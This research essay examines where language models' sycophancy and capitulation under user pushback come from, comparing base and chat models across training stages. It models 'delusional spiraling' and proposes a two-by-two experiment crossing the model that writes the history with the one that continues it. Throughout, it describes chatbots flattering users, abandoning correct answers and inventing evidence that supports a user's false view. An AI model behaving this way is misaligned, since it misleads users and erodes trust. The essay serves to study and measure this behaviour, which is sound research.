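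Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Huang and Cai's questions all have two options, so every objection points to an alternative, and base models in the smaller study also gave way when an objection did this. A model may also be more likely to abandon a verdict that someone else wrote for it than an answer it rated most probable. Some base models, including Olmo 3, may have learned to capitulate from the assistant-like text in their base training.

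Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions each released model gives way on under pressure, using its earlier checkpoints. They first accounted for questions on which the earlier checkpoint changed its verdict without pressure. In the three lineages they followed closely, predictions from pretraining checkpoints reduced the remaining error by at most 15 per cent. For the Olmo 3 7B reasoning model, predictions from the SFT checkpoint reduced it by 89 per cent and those from the DPO checkpoint by 91 per cent.

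Two chat models built on the same base model can have different weaknesses. When the user disagreed about the cookies, the chance that Hermes 3 would abandon the verdict it had been given rose from 12 to 94 per cent. For Meta's chat model, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, it rose only from 49 to 60 per cent. Testing a base model may therefore reveal that chat models built on it are likely to give in to users, but not in which situations.

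The base model removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the prediction error for five versions of Olmo 3 that went straight to RL without SFT, so this training preserved more of the original pattern. However, it used tasks such as mathematics and programming, and a reward based on human preferences might have changed the pattern more.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Researchers disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic before either study. Yao and colleagues cite 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, who found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

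Three papers from 2026 also conflict about where capitulation comes from. Genadi and colleagues found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time when merely challenged. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation grew mainly during preference training. Gupta and colleagues inserted misleading cues into prompts for five model families and concluded that base models "barely cave", so post-training must cause the weakness.

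Yao and colleagues suggest that these studies measured two behaviours: deference to a claim in the prompt, which comes from pretraining, and capitulation in conversation, which comes from post-training. This resolves some of the conflict, because Perez and colleagues tested agreement with an opinion in the prompt, which base models do show, while other researchers challenged an answer the model had already given.

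But it doesn't explain nostalgebraist's result, which came from the same kind of test as the result it contradicted, or why the small base models in Genadi and colleagues' study gave in to a bare challenge. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' single-turn results, in which post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models. Differences in the models, the wording and the prompt format probably matter too. For example, when Yao and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 base model a plain transcript with speaker labels, a professor's claim influenced it more than the user's, reversing the usual order.

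### From two turns to two hundred

The two studies of training stages each measured a single reply to a single objection. A long session may contain dozens of objections, and small differences in the replies can add up.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a chat model gives way to 50 per cent of objections and its base model to 5 per cent, and that each objection has an independent effect. The difference is large after one objection. After 50, the chat model is almost certain to have given way at least once, but so has the base model in 92 per cent of sessions. Recording only whether a model ever gave way would therefore hide most of the difference between them. In practice the objections wouldn't be independent, because the model's earlier replies, whether firm or apologetic, remain in its context and can influence later ones.

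Yao and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated pressure overturned more answers, including one by Tang and colleagues that continued for up to 25 turns. None of the comparisons between base and chat models described here goes beyond the second user message. They also measure narrower behaviour than the chat logs show. Switching from C to B on a multiple-choice question is quite unlike telling someone that they have made a historic discovery. No test so far shows whether a base model would make claims like that more often as a transcript grows.

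The tests also provide only limited evidence about the cause of capitulation. In Tülu 3, capitulation was already at its highest after SFT, which uses no reward. If the SFT examples contain assistants who apologise and change their answer whenever a user objects, the model will learn to do the same. The Tülu 3 result is evidence that post-training matters, but not that a reward model caused the behaviour.

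Human preferences could still have had an indirect effect through the SFT examples. The people or models that wrote the examples may have favoured agreeable replies, and developers may have selected examples that were agreeable. In OLMo 2 the rate also kept rising after SFT, and Blank and colleagues found that most of the increase occurred during preference training. Preference training may therefore increase capitulation in some lineages and reduce it in others.

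### A spiral with an unchanging model

A conversation can also get worse when the model's behaviour doesn't change. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot about a claim, such as that a vaccine is dangerous. The claim is false in their simulations, but the user begins with no view either way.

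In each round, the user states an opinion, picking each of the two sides with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. With probability $\pi$, it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever evidence best supports the stated opinion and inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly. The user assumes every reply is honest and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

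Each reply multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5. One misleading reply raises the user's confidence in the false claim from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second raises it to 69. Once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12, the user is over 99 per cent confident, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

The user's belief feeds back into the replies. If $b$ is the user's confidence in the false claim, the chance that the next reply supports it is

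$$\pi b+0.4\,(1-\pi).$$

Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic half the time. At first, 45 per cent of its replies support the false claim, so the user is slightly more likely to move towards the truth. But if a few misleading replies raise the user's confidence in the claim above 60 per cent, further replies are more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it. At 90 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of replies support the claim. Two users who start out identical can therefore end up with one certain that the claim is true and the other certain that it is false.

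Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was never sycophantic and occurred in half of the conversations when it always was. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made spirals less frequent but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals without eliminating them.

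The rate of sycophancy stays constant throughout each simulated conversation, and the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. Yet a judge who counted replies supporting the false claim would see the count rise as a spiral developed. Delusional replies in real chat logs could also become more frequent because the user's messages become more extreme while the model agrees as readily as it did at the start. However, real users are not ideal reasoners, and the simulation gives no estimate of how often this happens.

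To tell whether the model's behaviour changes, an experimenter has to keep the user's latest message the same and vary what comes before it. *DelusionEval* did this, and GPT-5.4 responded worse to the same messages when more of the conversation preceded them, so a user's increasingly extreme messages can't be the whole explanation. But the added context contained both the user's earlier statements and the assistant's earlier replies, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

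## What a match or a mismatch with base models would show

Suppose a chat model endorses a user's false theory more often at turn 200 than at turn 5. An experimenter gives the same conversation to its base model and counts how often that model endorses the theory. The count is evidence about whether the conversation's length or a reward used in training caused the failure, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect.

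The argument about length has three steps:

1. If length alone causes the failure, the base model will show it under matched conditions, in form, direction and content.
2. The base model does not show it.
3. Therefore length alone does not cause the failure.

Step 3 follows from the other two, but the reverse argument fails. If the base model does validate the theory, length is enough to cause the failure there, but the chat model may fail for a different reason. For example, the base model could be imitating online threads in which believers encourage each other, while the chat model learned that raters like praise.

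If the reward used in post-training causes the failure, the base model should fail less often than the chat model, or not at all. If the base model fails just as often, the failure doesn't require the reward. The reward could still contribute to the failure in the chat model, because another part of post-training might have reduced the failure while the reward increased it.

If the base model shows the failure less, the result fits the reward account but also several others. SFT may have taught the model to validate users; in Tülu 3, capitulation had already appeared by the SFT stage. The chat template or a warm persona that the developers chose could also be responsible. The user may also have written differently to the chat model than anyone would to a base model.

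A mismatch would be evidence against length as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether SFT or the reward was responsible. In an example with invented numbers, the three explanations start out equally probable. A mismatch has a 20 per cent chance of occurring if length is the cause, because the test is imperfect, and a 70 per cent chance if either SFT or the reward is. After a mismatch, the probability of length falls from 33 to 12.5 per cent, and the other two rise to about 44 per cent each.

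The post *The base model lens* recommends trying other explanations before attributing a chat model's behaviour to base-model habits. This order is sensible for a single odd reply, since almost any text resembles something in the pretraining data. The order matters less when someone can run the base model and measure how often it writes the same thing.

### What should count as a match

Step 1 is too strict in requiring a match in form. The lists that Ivgi and colleagues studied suggest that the same gap in knowledge can lead a base model to repeat itself and a chat model to make things up.

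When both models change in the same direction, whether the changes match in size depends on the scale. For example, validating replies might rise from 20 to 60 per cent in the chat model between turn 5 and turn 200, and from 4 to 20 per cent in the base model. The chat model's rate rises by 40 percentage points and the base model's by only 16, which looks like a mismatch. But the odds of a validating reply increase sixfold in both models, from 1:4 to 3:2 in the chat model and from 1:24 to 1:4 in the base model.

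Odds are the natural scale for the reward account because, in Shapira and colleagues' formula, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by a fixed factor. These numbers would mean that post-training multiplied the odds of validation by six at any length and that length had the same effect on the odds in both models, so neither post-training nor length would be the whole explanation.

Measuring only the divergence between two models is also risky. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked the divergence between a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, as both processed the same growing conversation, and found that it didn't grow without limit. Such a measure would stay flat if a base model and a chat model both became more validating at the same pace. An experimenter should therefore score each model's replies separately.

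### The mixed explanation

Under the mixed explanation, post-training supplies the content of the failure, and the tendency to continue existing text, learned in pretraining, amplifies it. A chat model begins with a slight bias towards praise. Its first few compliments enter the context and make another compliment more likely, because the model predicts text from context.

A simple formula captures the idea. Let $s$ be the share of recent assistant replies that validated the user. The chance that the next reply does so is

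$$p=a+b\,s,$$

where $a$ is the chance when no recent reply was validating and $b$ is the strength of the carry-over from earlier replies. As the session continues, the rate settles at $a/(1-b)$. With a carry-over of 0.6 in both models, a base model that starts at 5 per cent settles at 12.5 per cent, and a chat model that starts at 20 per cent settles at 50. The initial gap of 15 points has grown to 37.5, even though both models have the same amplifier.

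Some evidence from real conversations fits this explanation. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of the same 19 people whom Moore, Anthis and colleagues had studied. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message, whether from the user or the chatbot, raises the odds of later delusional messages from both, with an effect that fades each turn.

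A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own messages on its later ones had a half-life of 2.5 turns. On these estimates, a user's message still multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 1.3 two turns later, and one of the chatbot's own by about 2.1. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four pathways.

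Mehta and colleagues did not change any messages, so they could not rule out other causes of the pattern. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject will contain runs of delusional replies even if none of them influences the next. With a half-life of 2.5 turns, a compliment at turn 5 can affect turn 200 only if the replies in between keep renewing its effect.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that earlier replies matter. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, they used ordinary tasks, such as coding and mathematics, in which the user reveals the requirements over several messages. After each conversation, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

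Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the context. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that the conversations it compares, with and without the assistant's replies, also differ in length and in the position of each message. Li and colleagues controlled for length by repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, so the benefit came from removing the content.

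The team replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, and at 57.6 per cent of the positions they tried, the replacement made no difference to the outcome. Self-conditioning may therefore depend more on a few influential replies than on the steady build-up in the formula. The team tested only chat models, and the failures they studied were wrong answers, not flattery.

The mixed explanation may also separate the effects of pretraining and post-training too sharply. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that an activation direction associated with sycophancy appears very early in Olmo 3's pretraining and passes unchanged to the post-trained model. If so, post-training makes existing content more likely instead of creating it.

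Post-training could also contribute to the carry-over. According to the summary of the persona selection model in the essay *LLMs roleplay characters*, post-training teaches a model that a single persona, the Assistant, writes all of its text. Earlier replies would then be evidence of what that persona is like, so they could influence later replies more than they would in a base model.

### Obstacles to a matched test

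An experimenter can run the base model on a plain transcript and cut off its output when it starts the next speaker's turn. The chat template does not matter much, at least in short tests. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without the template, and it neither created nor removed the sycophancy they measured.

Plain text is still the safer format for a base model. Ettinger and colleagues tried including the special markers of a chat template in the data for Olmo 3's second phase of base training. The model then wrote the markers into its answers, and its score on a set of math problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could not find its answers. With the same layout in ordinary text, the score was 46. The developers removed the markers and the template from the final data. The chat model should therefore be tested in plain text as well as in its own template,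 to measure the template's effect.

Some of the base model's outputs will still not be replies. If 40 of 100 outputs are unusable and 6 of the other 60 are validating, the rate among usable replies is 10 per cent, but if the model had answered properly every time, the rate could have been anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. A study that leaves out unusable outputs should report how many there were.

Decoding is easier to match, as long as the base model runs at several temperatures, including one that brings its average entropy close to the chat model's.

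Recent pretraining data is a more serious problem, because a base model trained on chatbot text is no longer a baseline free of chatbot influence. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 per cent of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from close to zero before 2022. The share ranged from 11.6 per cent on the most central sites to 27.5 per cent on those with the fewest important links to them. Developers filter what they take from the archive, so the share in a given training set could be higher or lower.

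Most of the chat-model text in a base model's training data is probably not dialogue. A base model could learn a chat model's style from a product page the chat model wrote, but the page doesn't show an assistant giving in to a user. The base model is more likely to learn that behaviour from instruction data that developers add on purpose.

The second phase of Olmo 3's base training used 100 billion tokens. About 6 per cent were instruction data and 8 per cent were written-out reasoning, much of it produced by other models. Of the instruction data, 1.1 billion tokens came from the SFT set for Tülu 3, with the messages separated by blank lines. The other 5 billion came from Flan, which turns existing test questions into instructions and seems unlikely to teach flattery.

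Other base models' training data includes similar material. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the pool for OLMo 2's second training phase. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post about base models declining harmful requests, points out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by its predecessor, Qwen 1.5.

This contamination makes a base model more like a chat model, so it weakens the evidence from a match more than the evidence from a mismatch. A base model that validates users as often as its chat version may have learned to do so from chatbot text. The case that post-training causes the validation is stronger if the base model validates users much less despite having seen such text. Huang and Cai saw capitulation rise when instruction data entered Olmo 3's training, which suggests that the effect of contamination can be large.

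One remedy is to use a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added, but its context window may be too short for a long session. Olmo 3's window held only 8,192 tokens, enough for 27 exchanges of 300 tokens each, until after the phase that added the instruction data.

A better test would use two base models that differ only in this part of their data. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a pair while developing Olmo 3, one with instruction data and written-out reasoning and one without, to compare their test scores. Extending both models' context windows and running them on long conversations would directly measure the effect of contamination.

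The user's side of the chat is the hardest part to match, because people respond to what the model writes. Someone whose chatbot has called their theory a breakthrough may next ask where to publish it. If an experimenter swaps the chatbot's earlier replies for a base model's, that question still implies that someone praised the theory. A fixed script of user messages written in advance avoids this problem, but some of the messages will fit the replies badly.

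A simulated user can respond to each model's actual replies, but its own habits also affect the conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives an example in which a real user, who had just learned that they were talking to a language model called Assistant, asked whether it knew about a particular piece of software. Writing as the user, the chat version of Mistral Small 24B said it was nice to meet the assistant and asked what it could do. The base version asked what the assistant could teach it. A simulated user that is too polite could encourage validating replies, so an experimenter should compare results from a simulated user with results from a fixed script.

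### A two-by-two experiment

A better test would separate the effect of the model that wrote the earlier replies from the effect of the model that writes the next one. A base model and its chat version each write the assistant's side of a 200-exchange conversation, using the same scripted user messages. Each model then adds one reply to both conversations, answering the same final user message. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote the reply decides whether it validates the user's false theory. The rates in this table are invented.

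| History | Base model continues | Chat model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the base model | 10% | 25% |
| Written by the chat model | 50% | 60% |

In this table, the base model readily continues a pattern of validation but rarely starts one. An experimenter with only part of the table could easily miss this. When each model continues its own history, the rates are 10 per cent for the base model and 60 per cent for the chat model, which suggests that post-training is entirely responsible. When both continue the chat model's transcript, the rates are 50 and 60 per cent, which makes the failure look like ordinary base-model behaviour.

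The formula for the mixed explanation makes this more precise. Suppose validating replies made up 10 per cent of the base model's history and 60 per cent of the chat model's. The base model's rate is 40 points higher with the chat model's history than with its own, so its carry-over is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ and its starting rate is 2 per cent. The same calculation for the chat model gives a carry-over of 0.7 and a starting rate of 18 per cent. Post-training would then have made the first validating reply nine times as likely while slightly weakening the tendency to continue in the same way.

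The next table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form, assuming the chat model reaches 60 per cent on its own history.

| Explanation | Base history, base continues | Base history, chat continues | Chat history, base continues | Chat history, chat continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reward affects each reply, whatever the history | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
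| Post-training has lost its effect by turn 200 | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed explanation | 10% | 25% | 50% | 60% |

The 10 per cent for the base model on its own history is the clearest evidence against length alone as the explanation. The 50 per cent for the base model on the chat model's history rules out the explanation that the reward affects each reply separately. But if the reward also makes each overly agreeable reply encourage the next, the history matters as well. The predictions would then be much the same as those of the mixed explanation, and the two-by-two table can't distinguish the two.

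To find which stage of training supplied the content, the experimenter would have the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints also write histories and continue them. With four stages of training, the table has 16 cells. If histories written by the SFT checkpoint already produce nearly as much validation as those from the finished model, SFT supplied most of the content. If the rate of validation jumps only at DPO or RL, the preferences or rewards used in those stages probably supplied most of it.

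Even a jump at the RL stage wouldn't show that training had over-optimised the reward, because people might prefer the more validating model on reflection. The reward would then still track what they want. To show over-optimisation, the experimenter would need several checkpoints from the RL stage and evidence that people, on reflection, judged the replies to be worse as the reward kept rising.

Varying the length of the history would help test whether post-training loses its effect as the history grows. If it does, the two models should differ on a short history and become more alike on a long one, even when both histories contain the same share of validating replies. Under the mixed explanation, the difference between the models should depend on that share, not on length. A history of neutral replies with the same number of tokens would be a further check. If length alone is the cause,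 both models should validate the theory after that history too.

### How much of the experiment exists

Published work covers parts of this design, but none of it appears to include a base model. The closest study is *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, by Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026). They tested nine chat models in every combination of one model that wrote the earlier replies and one that wrote the last. One task had ten questions about a passage of text, and the other had three rounds of instructions, each adding to the ones before.

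Earlier replies in the conversation could improve or worsen a model's performance. GPT-5 nano followed all the accumulated instructions 13 percentage points more often after replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 8 points less often after replies from GPT-5 nano than after its own. In the question task, models sometimes stuck to mistakes in earlier answers even though the passage was still in the context.

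Khraishi and colleagues then modelled each change in score as the sum of an average effect, an effect of the model that wrote the history and an effect of the model that continued it. This sum explained 70 per cent of the variation in one task and 74 per cent in the other. A model's influence as a writer was fairly consistent between the tasks (correlation about 0.6), but its sensitivity to other models' histories was not (about 0.2). A base model's carry-over on coding tasks might therefore be a poor guide to its carry-over in emotional conversations.

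The replays by Moore and colleagues resemble one row of the table, because different chat models continue the same histories. GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32 per cent of the time, twice as often as GPT-5.4 but less often than GPT-4o. The continuing model therefore makes a large difference when the history stays the same. However, these models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

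An open family such as Olmo would allow the full experiment, but the experiment would need far more conversations than the five per checkpoint in the earlier self-conversation test. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 390 independent conversations per cell. In the invented table, the two models' responses to the change of history differ by only 5 points, and detecting that would take about 2,400.
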